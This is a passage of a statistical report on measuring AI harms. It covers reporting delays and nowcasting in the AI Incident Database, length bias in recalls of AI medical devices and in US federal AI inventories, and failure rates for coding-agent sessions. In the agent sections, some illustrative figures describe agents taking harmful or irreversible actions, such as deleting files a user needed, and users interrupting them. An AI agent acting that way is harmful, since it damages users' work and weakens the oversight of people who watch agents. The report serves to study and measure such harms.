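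AIM's automatic collection is better suited to measuring attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it to track the share of coverage given to each of 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. But coverage has its own length bias. If articles about a harm appear at a steady pace for as long as it lasts, counting them weights each harm by its duration, as a snapshot does.

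The databases seldom record how many people were harmed. AIID's field for harmed parties usually names a group, such as "elderly scam victims", without a number. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for the same chatbot harms they had looked for in AIM, and had a language model estimate the numbers. The search found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. From 2024 to 2025, the number of entries grew sixfold, while the estimated number of harms grew at least 5,000-fold.

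Neither figure is believable as a trend. Two of the 12 entries account for nearly all the harms. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a study of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Three more entries describe safety tests. If the OpenAI statement is the source of the weekly 0.15% figure, the total also mixes a prevalence with a count of events.

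Even in an accurate count of people, a family that spent a week disputing a false debt would count the same as one that lost its children for years. Measuring harm in person-months would reflect the difference. It would also show the average number of people suffering at a time, since 1,200 person-months over a year means an average of 100 people. Calculating person-months requires the date when each person's harm ended.

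## Late reports and revised annual counts

AIID's most quoted numbers are its annual totals, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes each spring in its AI Index report. In the latest edition, the chapter *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual total had stayed under 100 until 2022. The event counted in this section is an AIID incident. Reporting delay means the time from an incident to its entry in the database, except where a source measures something else.

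Journalists and researchers often cite these totals as evidence that AI is doing more harm. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Malicious uses such as scams grew the most, to eight times their 2022 level, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, told Booth that AI "is already causing real world harm" but that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. In *Responsible AI*, the same chapter of the previous year's AI Index, Reuel (2025) attributes the increase to wider use of AI, greater public awareness and perhaps more frequent reporting.

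Reporting delays can't explain the rise, because they make the newest year's count too low and on their own would hide growth. The count for ten months of 2025 exceeded the count for all of 2024, even though late reports about 2024 had had much longer to arrive. Delays do distort estimates of how fast incidents are growing, and they can make incidents appear to fall at the end of a series.

### One year, two totals

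Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, reports 123 incidents for 2023, 32.3% more than in 2022. A year later, Reuel reports 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. The 2023 count must therefore have risen to 149 between the two editions, an increase of 26, or 21%.

| Year of incident | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93 (implied) | – | – |
| 2023 | 123 | 149 (implied) | – |
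| 2024 | – | 233 | 233 |
| 2025 | – | – | 362 |

The implied totals come from the published percentages, and a dash means the chapter's text gives no figure. The 2023 edition is missing because it used a different database, AIAAIC. According to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023), that edition stopped at 2021 because AIAAIC was still verifying its entries for 2022. Leaving out the newest year is a simple protection against late reports, but it means the figures are already old when they are published.

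The 56.4% increase compares a 2023 total that had an extra year to grow with a 2024 total that did not. First published totals, which are the same age, suggest that growth slowed from 89% in 2024 (from 123 to 233 incidents) to 55% in 2025. Anyone who reads the 2025 and 2026 editions in turn would instead conclude that incidents are growing steadily by about 55% a year.

The total for 2024 is the same in both editions, which is odd given that the 2023 total grew by a fifth. The 2026 edition may repeat the previous edition's figure, or editors may have worked through the 2024 reports sooner and left fewer to add. If the 2024 total had also risen by 21%, to about 282, the 2025 total of 362 would be an increase of only 28%. That comparison would understate the increase, because late reports will raise the 2025 total too.

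### Late reports or late editing

The 26 extra incidents could have reached the database in several ways. A newspaper might have revealed in 2024 that a system had harmed someone in 2023. A contributor might have submitted an old article that nobody had sent in. Editors might have split one incident into two or corrected a date. Only the first is a late report in the ordinary sense. The AI Index publishes totals, so readers can't tell from them how many of the 26 came about in each way.

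An analyst could get a better answer from AIID's weekly exports by listing the 2023 incidents that are in an export from early 2025 but not in one from early 2024, then checking when the earliest article about each one was published. If that article is from 2023, the delay was in adding the incident to the database rather than in the news coverage.

Quarterly counts from Surfshark, a company that sells online privacy tools, provide some evidence of uneven editing. Its *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) used AIID data from 16 January 2024 and counted 54 incidents in the first quarter of 2023, 33 in the second, 14 in the third and 22 in the fourth. (These add up to 123, the AI Index figure, although Surfshark gives the year's total as 121.) Surfshark suggests that incidents fell because companies had started to prevent them.

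Late reports, the obvious alternative explanation, don't fit the pattern well. The fourth quarter had ended only 16 days before Surfshark collected the data, so it should have been the least complete, yet it had more incidents than the third. The later revision also added too few incidents to explain the pattern. Even if all 26 belonged to the second half of the year, that half would have 62, compared with 87 in the first.

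A slowdown in editing fits the timing better. The AI Incident Database's blog has roundups of new incidents for every month from July 2022 to July 2026 except July to December 2023. In February 2024 the organisation behind the database announced a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute. The missing roundups are only weak evidence that editors were adding fewer incidents, and there may have been a real fall after the rush of stories about ChatGPT early in 2023. But if editing did slow down, the 2023 count of 123 was unusually low, and part of the 89% growth in 2024 came from editors catching up.

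Staffing and rules changed earlier too. The database was advertising for its founding staff in March 2022, and that year was the first with a total near 100. In December 2022 it began to distinguish between incidents, issues and variants. Both counts of 2023 came after that change, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but it may affect comparisons with earlier years.

The OECD's AIM offers a partial check, because software selects its incidents and its count doesn't depend on the number of volunteers. Stanford HAI reports that AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326, and that both databases show a sharp rise. This makes it less likely that human editing accounts for most of the growth. Growing media interest could still be a cause, since it would raise both counts, and AIM's method changed in November 2024.

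### How nowcasting works

Nowcasting estimates how large a recent count will be once the late reports are in. If F(a) is the share of incidents that enter the database within a time a, then

eventual count ≈ count so far / F(a)

In this invented example, an analyst looks at a database on 31 December and knows from past years how quickly incidents reach it. Each month's share is an average over all incidents in that month.

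| Month of incident | Entered by 31 December | Share expected by then | Estimated eventual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 34 | 85% | 40 |
| November | 27 | 60% | 45 |
| December | 15 | 30% | 50 |

The raw count falls by more than half in two months, while the estimated number of incidents rises by a quarter. A regulator who looked only at the raw count might credit a new safety rule for the fall.

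The newest month has the least reliable estimate. If 12 or 18 December incidents had happened to enter the database by the end of the month instead of 15, the estimate would be 40 or 60. With 15 incidents, it would be 75 if the share expected by then were really 20%. Nowcasting also adds only incidents that will eventually enter the database, so it leaves out harms that nobody ever reports.

In the AI Index totals, the first count for 2023 included 123 of the 149 incidents known a year later, or 83%. If the same share applies to 2025, the first count of 362 will grow to about 440. That figure is better treated as an illustration than a forecast, because it is based on a single year in which editing may have been unusually slow, and the 2023 total may still be growing.

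### Why recent incidents make delays look short

Estimating F from recent incidents captures current reporting habits but makes delays look too short, because an incident from last month can't yet have been reported a year late. The same right truncation made AIDS incubation periods look short.

Suppose 40 incidents happen every month. Half of them enter the database in the same month, a quarter enter three months later, and a quarter enter twelve months later. (These figures are invented.) At the end of December, an analyst estimates the delays from everything that happened from July onwards:

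- Each of the six months has 20 incidents that arrived at once, for a total of 120.
- July, August and September each have another 10 that arrived three months later, for a total of 30.
- None of the incidents with a twelve-month delay has arrived.

The analyst sees 120 immediate entries out of 150 and concludes that 80% of incidents are entered in the month they happen, but the true share is 50%. December has 20 incidents so far. Dividing by 80% gives an estimate of 25, but the eventual count will be 40.

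Correcting for right truncation recovers only some of the missing incidents. Among the months old enough to show a three-month delay, two thirds of the entries were immediate, so the corrected count is 20 divided by two thirds, or 30. No method that uses only six months of data can recover the remaining 10 incidents. To estimate those, the analyst also needs data on older incidents and has to assume that reporting habits haven't changed much since.

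### Delays in reports about autonomous vehicles

Abraham and colleagues applied a nowcast to AIID's incidents involving autonomous vehicles. Their data cover 565 reports of 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. They measured each delay from the incident date to the report date, excluding negative delays and delays of more than five years. The mean delay was 170 days. They fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, because it matched the data better than two alternatives. In the fitted distribution, the logarithm has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59.

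The nowcast adjusts only the latest six months. According to the paper's appendix, six months is the 95th percentile of the observed delays, so only about 5% of reports should arrive later than that.

The fitted distribution implies something quite different. The parameter table gives no unit, but the unit is probably days, because in months the median delay would be well over a year. The results below are calculated from the two parameters and do not appear in the paper.

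| Quantity | All delays | Delays up to five years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | e^2.84, or 17 days | 15 days |
| Mean | e^(2.84 + 2.59²/2), or about 490 days | about 110 days |
| Share arriving after six months | 18% | 15% |
| Time by which 95% have arrived | 3.3 years | 20 months |

The five-year limit accounts for the gap between the mean of 490 days and the reported 170. Under the fitted distribution, fewer than 4% of delays exceed five years, but they contribute most of the mean. Without them, the mean falls to about 110 days, which is below the reported figure.

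The six-month window is harder to explain. Suppose that half of the delays are at most 17 days, that 95% are at most six months (183 days) and that none exceeds five years (1,826 days). The highest possible mean is then

0.5 × 17 + 0.45 × 183 + 0.05 × 1,826 ≈ 182 days

The mean could reach 182 only if every delay were at the top of its range, and a mean of 170 would require nearly the same. Real delays are not distributed like that, so one of the published figures may describe a different set of records from the others, or the observed median may be far from the fitted one. If the fitted distribution is right, a month that has just left the window still lacks about a sixth of its reports, but the nowcast treats it as complete.

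Charniga and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a delay estimate also publish its main percentiles and uncertainty, both with and without the correction for right truncation. Those figures would probably settle the question here.

### Reports are not incidents

The vehicle delays are also measured for each report, whereas a count of incidents depends on when each incident first entered the database. There are 7.5 reports per incident on average, and many are follow-up coverage. An article about a trial two years after a crash has a delay of two years, even if the crash entered the database the following week. Heavily covered incidents also get more weight, because each report counts separately.

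In an invented example, a fatal crash has twelve reports, six the next day and six 600 days after the crash, when a court case ends. Three minor crashes have one report each, ten days after the crash. The mean delay over all 15 reports is 242 days, and 40% of reports arrive after six months. But the mean delay to each incident's first report is less than 8 days, and no incident is first reported after six months.

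The appendix describes adding up reports by month, but the vehicle analysis counts incidents, which never exceed four a month. A delay distribution for reports does not fit that count. Six months may be long enough for incidents even if it is too short for reports, so the 18% does not estimate how many incidents are missing.

The delay to the first report would be closer to what a nowcast of a database needs, which is the delay to database entry. The delay to entry is longer because somebody has to submit the article and an editor has to review it. The 26 incidents added to the 2023 count show that submission and review, or the reporting before them, can take many months.

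Simple division also can't correct a recent month whose only incident hasn't been reported yet, because zero divided by any share is still zero. This is a problem in the vehicle data, where 57% of the months have no incidents.

### Deepfakes and the one-day delay

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found much shorter delays. Their data contain 296 incidents and 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025. Incidents before 2019 often had delays of several years because people discovered them later. After 2021, the median delay was one day, the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of delays were under four months. They take this as a sign that the database "captures near-real-time public concern".

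The median delay of one day probably understates how long incidents take to enter the database. The paper's glossary defines the delay as ending when an incident is "recorded or published in a database", but one day is much more plausible for the publication of a news article than for a database entry that depends on volunteers and editors. AIID's dating rules also shorten some delays, since an incident with no better date is given the publication date of its source and so appears to have no delay.

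Right truncation probably contributes as well. About 106 of the 296 deepfake incidents happened in the last eight months of the data. The researchers' copy of AIID dates from 13 October 2025, so none of those incidents could show a delay of nine months or more. The 97.7% share is calculated directly from the observed delays, without correcting for this.

The nowcast for deepfakes multiplies the newest month's count by at most five. Abraham and colleagues say this limit prevents implausible corrections but could leave recent counts too low if long delays are more common than they appear. With a median delay of one day, more than half of September's reports should have arrived by 13 October, so the multiplier should be below two. If the nowcast used a multiplier near five, either the median or the multiplier is wrong.

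Differences in reporting delay between types of incident affect estimates of the total, because the mix of types has changed. According to MIT's *Incident timeline*, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, a share that has risen dramatically since 2022. Suppose 90% of deepfake incidents and 50% of all others enter the database within a month (both figures are invented). When deepfakes are a fifth of incidents, 58% of the total arrives within a month. When they are half, 70% does. An analyst who applied the old 58% to a new count of 70 would estimate 121 incidents instead of 100, and would mistake the change in mix for a surge in incidents.

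Abraham and colleagues suggest that future models let the delays change over time, for instance when editors change their practice. Separate nowcasts for each type of incident would also help, but some types have very little data. There were 75 vehicle incidents in more than ten years, so an analyst who used only the last two or three years to keep the delay estimates current would have few cases left.

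## Length bias in device recalls, public registers and agent sessions

Incident databases rarely contain launch dates, but medical regulators, government agencies and AI companies keep records that do. These records have different gaps and different events of interest, which are recalls for medical devices, the end of use or development for public-sector systems, and harmful actions for AI agents.

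| Data | Sampling unit | Start date | End date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls of AI medical devices | a device, or one recall of it | clearance by the regulator | recall | first sale, amount of use, quiet withdrawals |
| US federal AI inventories | a use of AI on a yearly list | start of operation or pilot | none, only a "retired" label | systems that came and went between lists |
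| Studies of cancelled public systems | a system that ended | a year, for some cases | a year, for some cases | systems still running, cancellations nobody noticed |
| Coding-agent logs | a turn or a session | agent starts work | agent stops | other companies' products |
| Samples of agents' actions | one action | time of the action | none | the session that the action belonged to |

### Recalls of AI medical devices

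The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admits most devices to the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting a recall that covered two devices as two. Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, and the researchers suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures.

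Growth could produce a similar pattern. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, estimates that yearly authorisations of AI devices grew by 35% a year from 2016 to 2025, doubling about every 2.3 years. Three quarters of the 950 devices had been on the market for less than five years. A device cleared in early 2024 could not yet have had a late recall.

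To test how much this matters, suppose that a device is equally likely to be recalled at every age. The share of recalls in the first year would then equal the share of device-years (one device on the market for one year) from devices in their first year. The table estimates this share from Alshahrani's counts, assuming that authorisations were evenly spread within each period that has a known count. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* also covers 950 devices and ends in June 2024, so the last row adds enough devices in the first half of 2024 to reach 950.

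| Authorised | Devices | Average years of follow-up | Device-years | Device-years in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 19.4 | 816 | 42 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 6.6 | 1,255 | 190 |
| 2020–2022 | 405 | 3.3 | 1,352 | 405 |
| 2023 | 226 | 1.4 | 320 | 226 |
| January–June 2024 | 87 | 0.7 | 58 | 58 |
| Total | 950 | 4.0 | 3,801 | 921 |

A constant recall rate would put 921/3,801, or 24%, of recalls in the first year. The oldest devices add many device-years, though some have probably gone out of use. Excluding the oldest devices raises the figure to 29%. So growth alone would put a large share of recalls in the first year, but not 43%.

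Growth explains more of the contrast with ordinary devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues say that 43.4% is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, citing *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). That study followed devices cleared from 2008 to 2017, at a steady pace of about 2,825 a year, until the end of 2019. Average follow-up was therefore about seven years, so a constant recall rate would put only 14% of recalls in the first year.

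If the actual first-year share for ordinary devices was about 22%, or half of 43.4%, their recall rate was about 1.7 times as high in the first year as later. Applying the same pattern to the AI devices' shorter follow-up gives a first-year share of 35%, or 41% without the oldest devices. Device age could therefore explain most of the apparent difference between AI devices and others. This calculation is rough because the 22% is only implied and the two studies counted recalls differently.

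Following launch cohorts answers the question more directly. A device cleared in June 2024 counts as at risk for about five months and is then right-censored. Having few old devices reduces both the number of late recalls and the number of devices at risk of a late recall, so it doesn't make early recalls look more common.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues also published a survival curve of this kind, in which 96.6% of devices were free of recalls at one year, 93.5% at three years and 91.8% at five. These figures imply about 3.5 first recalls per 100 device-years in the first year, 1.6 in years two and three, and 0.9 in years four and five. The early concentration is therefore real, although few devices were recalled in their first year.

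However, the curve combines devices cleared in different years. Only devices cleared before late 2019 could be followed for five years, while much of the evidence on the first year comes from newer ones. If recent devices are less reliable, or if manufacturers now recall them sooner, the combined curve will fall steeply at first even if the recall risk for devices cleared in the same year doesn't change as they age. Separate curves for each clearance year would show whether age or clearance year matters more, but with 60 recalled devices they would be imprecise.

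*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and treated those without a recall as censored. Manufacturers had recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. That median is right-truncated, but the fitted model also uses the other 860 devices and suggests a nearly constant risk of recall. For a typical device with a clinical study and no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall is 0.93% by 90 days and 3.69% by 365 days, almost in proportion to time. The survival curve instead shows a falling rate. The curve is probably the better guide to how risk changes with age because it doesn't assume a particular shape, but neither study has many recalls.

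The same model treats safety reports as if they were known from the day of authorisation, although they arrive later. Alligon and colleagues describe a similar error in a study that found Oscar-winning actors lived almost four years longer than their peers, since the winners had to survive long enough to win. The link between reports and recalls is hard to interpret because a device has to stay on the market long enough to collect reports, and a recall may itself prompt reports.

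Looking only at recalled devices can reverse a comparison. Premarket approval, the FDA's route for high-risk devices, requires much stronger evidence than 510(k) clearance. Earlier studies had found that devices with 510(k) clearance were up to 11.5 times as likely to be recalled. Dubin and colleagues report that 510(k) devices made up 97% of recalled devices, but also 99% of the devices that reached the market. After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices. Ren and colleagues nevertheless cite the study's finding that most recalls involved 510(k) devices, and suggest that less rigorous routes may lead to more problems, which a count of recalls can't support.

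Recall dates and causes also need careful interpretation. A chart in the study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues has a category for recalls that began before clearance. These may involve earlier versions of a product, since the FDA's list gives each newly authorised version its own entry. Alshahrani reduced 1,614 entries to 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are for imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, whose recalls may have nothing to do with AI. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. An estimate of how often the AI itself fails must separate software faults from other causes.

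### What a list of surviving systems leaves out

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases, the specific purposes for which they develop, buy or use AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The inventory has a field for when a use case became operational or its pilot began, but none for when or why it ended. An agency must list a discontinued use case as retired in the next inventory, and may leave it out of later ones.

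The definition of "retired" also requires the use case to have been in the previous year's inventory. A system that an agency starts and scraps between two inventories may never appear, so the list is left-truncated.

In a hypothetical example, an agency starts 100 systems in January 2024, none of which were on an earlier list. It scraps 30 before the December 2024 inventory, another 20 during 2025 and none in 2026.

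| Inventory | In use | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 70 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 50 | 20 |
| December 2026 | 50 | 0 |

Someone who reads only the 2026 inventory sees 50 working systems and no failures. The list would be the same if the agency had started 50 systems and kept them all, or started 500 and scrapped 450. A reader who saved all three inventories would find that 20 of 70 systems ended, or 29%. That rate is correct for systems that survived until the first inventory, but half of all the systems the agency launched had ended.

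The real inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the published file, counts 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 in pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 without any of these labels. The retired entries are 8.7% of the total, close to the roughly 9% reported in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

That percentage makes retirement look too rare. Retired entries come from the 2024 inventory, so the right denominator is the size of that inventory, which was much smaller than the 2025 one. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at about 2,133, which gives a retirement share of 15%. The share is 18% with the lower total of 1,757 in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Neither share is a failure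 rate, because some retired entries are projects that agencies abandoned before deployment and others may be working systems that agencies replaced.

Even 15% may be far below the share of entries that ended. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched only just over 1,000 use cases between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. If the 2024 list had 2,133 entries, about 1,100 have no match. Agencies may have renamed them, moved them to a new combined list of common commercial tools, removed them under changed rules, or stopped using them without reporting it. If all the unmatched entries had ended, and none were among the 314 already marked as retired, about two thirds of the 2024 list would be gone. The true share is probably much nearer to 15% than to two thirds, but the published data can't rule out a figure considerably above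 15%.

Permanent identifiers would solve much of this problem. OMB requires them and forbids agencies from reusing a retired system's identifier, but it lets agencies delete the identifier column from their public inventories. FedScoop reports that some agencies don't maintain identifiers at all. A researcher could still narrow the range by choosing 100 unmatched entries at random and asking the agencies what happened to them.

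Growth in the inventory is also a poor measure of growth in launches. NASA went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the rise came from changes in reporting, not from any major change in use. An analyst who used the inventory's growth rate to correct for how new federal systems are would overcorrect. The systems' start dates are a better guide to growth in launches. A NASA system that began in 2019 but first appeared in the inventory in 2025 should count as at risk only from 2025.

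### Studies of cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Officials had cancelled 31 after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and many of the systems they covered may never have run.

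Concern within government about effectiveness played a part in 31 of the 61 decisions to end a system, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, and legal action in 19. Nobody can calculate a cancellation rate from these cases, because the number of systems that governments started is unknown. Redden and colleagues note that without public registries it is hard to identify patterns with certainty.

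The cases came from experts' suggestions and searches of news reports, government documents and websites. Of the 31 systems cancelled after use, 17 had drawn investigative or critical media coverage. A search that relies partly on the news will find those cases more easily than systems that were quietly switched off, so the share with such coverage is probably lower among all cancelled systems.

The study gives start and end years for 12 systems in its detailed case studies. The median span is four years, with a range from one year (a Danish child-welfare model) to eleven (the Los Angeles police's use of the crime-prediction tool PredPol). The median is not a reliable estimate of how long public algorithms typically last. The main research ended in September 2020, so a system launched in 2016 could be included only if it ended within about four years, which biases the median downward. Systems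 that failed quickly may have escaped notice, which would bias it upward. Some of the spans also include development time.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) has a narrower sample of 40 algorithms that organisations abandoned because of actual or potential harms. It identifies six phases in the campaigns against them: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases describe how successful campaigns unfold, but they can't show which steps make success more likely, because unsuccessful campaigns may also have spread their findings widely and negotiated with the owner. To learn what leads to abandonment, a researcher would also need to include harmful algorithms that stayed in use.

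A register that kept every retired entry, with its end date and the reason it was retired, would include both survivors and failures. Researchers could then follow each launch cohort, as they do with medical devices.

### How long agents work

An AI agent is a system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works in a single turn. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A session can contain many turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

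These figures give every turn equal weight, so they are not length-biased. A snapshot of the turns in progress at one moment would contain a much larger share of long turns, because a 45-minute turn is 60 times as likely to be under way as a 45-second one. Anthropic says the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, but use barely grows during a single turn, so each turn's chance of being in the snapshot is still almost exactly proportional to its length.

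If turn lengths follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes, the median turn in a snapshot lasts 4.3 minutes. Turns longer than 45 minutes make up 0.1% of all turns but about 4% of those in progress. With the earlier 99.9th percentile of 25 minutes, the median in a snapshot would be 2.7 minutes. Someone who relied on snapshots would report that the typical turn had become 60% longer, even though the true median had not changed. These figures assume a log-normal distribution, and the real one could have a different tail.

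### Sampling by action

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies build on its models. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent. It acknowledges that sampling this way over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row. A sampled call is 30 times as likely to come from a particular session with 300 calls as from one with 10.

Software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the tool calls, but its share of sessions could be much smaller. If coding sessions averaged 50 calls and all others averaged 10 (both figures are invented), coding would make up a sixth of sessions. Weighting each call by one over the number of calls in its session would give the share of sessions, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link calls from outside customers into sessions.

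Rates per action can also understate how often a user encounters a rare event. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If those actions were spread independently across sessions, a session with 200 actions would have an 80% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long sessions would have none and others would have several. Irreversible actions are also not necessarily harmful.

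Anthropic can sample whole sessions of its own product. In a later study of expertise, it analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Sampling by session avoids the bias toward sessions with many actions, but frequent users still count more than occasional users.

### Failure per session, per action and per hour

The following dataset is invented. A failure is a harmful action, such as deleting files the user needed, and no session has more than one failure. Short sessions last 6 minutes and have 10 actions each, while long sessions last 5 hours and have 300.

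| | Short sessions | Long sessions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Actions | 900 | 3,000 | 3,900 |
| Hours | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Failures | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Failures per session | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Failures per action | 1% | 0.17% | 0.36% |
| Failures per hour | 1 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

A long session is five times as likely to fail as a short one, but it has a sixth as many failures per action and a tenth as many per hour. The rate per session is relevant to a user deciding whether to hand over a whole task. The hourly rate is more useful to a company that pays staff to watch agents, because it shows how many failures they should catch per hour of watching.

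How an auditor picks sessions matters as much as which rate they choose. Suppose the auditor picks sessions in one of three ways and checks whether each session has a failure at any point.

| Auditor selects | Long sessions in the sample | Sessions in the sample with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| sessions at random | 10% | 14% |
| actions at random, then the session each belongs to | 77% | 41% |
| moments at random, then a session in progress | 85% | 44% |

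The second and third methods make failure look about three times as common as it is. The auditor could correct them by weighting each session by the inverse of its number of actions or its hours. Checking only the sampled action would also avoid the bias, but it would estimate the 0.36% failure rate per action rather than the 14% per session.

A shift towards longer sessions can move the failure rates in opposite directions. If 20 of the 100 sessions were long and the failure rate within each type stayed the same, there would be 18 failures. The rate per session would rise from 14% to 18%, while the rate per action would fall from 0.36% to 0.26% and the hourly rate from 0.24 to 0.17. A company could accurately report fewer failures per action while a larger share of its users' sessions failed. Reporting failures separately for short and long sessions would show that neither rate had changed.

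Interruptions complicate all three rates. Anthropic found that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, most often to supply missing technical context or corrections. An interrupted turn is right-censored, but not at random, because a user who sees an agent about to delete the wrong folder will stop it. Counting interrupted turns as trouble-free would make the estimated rates too low for agents that run unattended, because no user would be there to stop them.

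## Tests of corrected rates on vehicles, deepfakes and chatbots

AI companies can count their own agents' sessions, but outsiders who want to turn incident counts into rates need public data on exposure. Santoro considers vehicles the one area of AI where such data largely exist, because regulators collect data on both crashes and miles driven. In studies from 2026, two teams tried to calculate rates with whatever data they could find. Abraham and colleagues studied vehicles and deepfakes, while Mengesha and colleagues studied vehicles, chatbots and several kinds of misuse. This section covers vehicle incidents and crashes, deepfake incidents, and harmful chatbot responses.

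### News reports against mandatory reports

Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous miles once a year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check AIID, which relies mostly on news reports. If AIID's vehicle incidents reflect what happens on the road, they should rise and fall with the mandatory reports.

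AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late news coverage, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month of both series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

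Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". No DMV month was in that phase, so agreement could not have exceeded 46%.

Small counts also limit the correlation. If AIID had recorded a random 8% of collisions, which is roughly the ratio of the two counts, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4, so 0.4 is a fairer benchmark than 1. This estimate assumes that the DMV's monthly count averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, which is a guess based on its range. The observed correlation of 0.123 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.33, so AIID probably did worse than a random sample of the same size.

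The length of the comparison is also unclear. The study gives it as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span 74 months. A period of 85 months starting in January 2019 would end in January 2026, almost a year after the AIID vehicle data end. If the analysis treated the extra months as free of AIID incidents, it understated the agreement.

The records differ more clearly for the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023. Its collisions in the DMV data then fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. In AIID, the average for all autonomous vehicles was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attribute this increase to a surge in media coverage.

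### Incidents per million miles

From December 2020 to November 2024, AIID recorded 39 vehicle incidents, and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles to the DMV. Abraham and colleagues calculate a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 per month, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

That slope means a fall of about 1.1 incidents per million miles over four years, which would be a large improvement. However, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3 to a rise of about 0.9. The study takes the result as a sign that growth in driving explains the incident counts, rather than rising risk. That may be right, but the data are also compatible with a rate that rose by more than half its average.

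The incidents and the miles also cover different driving. The miles are from California, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions, and some involve Teslas under human supervision, whose miles are not in the total. If, hypothetically, 15 of the 39 incidents happened outside California or in supervised cars, excluding them would lower the rate to 1.03.

Some miles may also be missing, because the total comes from reports by companies testing vehicles, and these may leave out commercial service. Reported miles peaked at 1.05 million a month in August 2023. Industry estimates cited by Mengesha and colleagues show national autonomous mileage growing by 26 million in the year to June 2024 and by 75 million in the following eleven months. Much of that growth may have happened in other states, but a peak in 2023 would be surprising if the DMV total covered all autonomous driving in California.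 If the missing share grew over time, the true rate fell faster than the calculated one.

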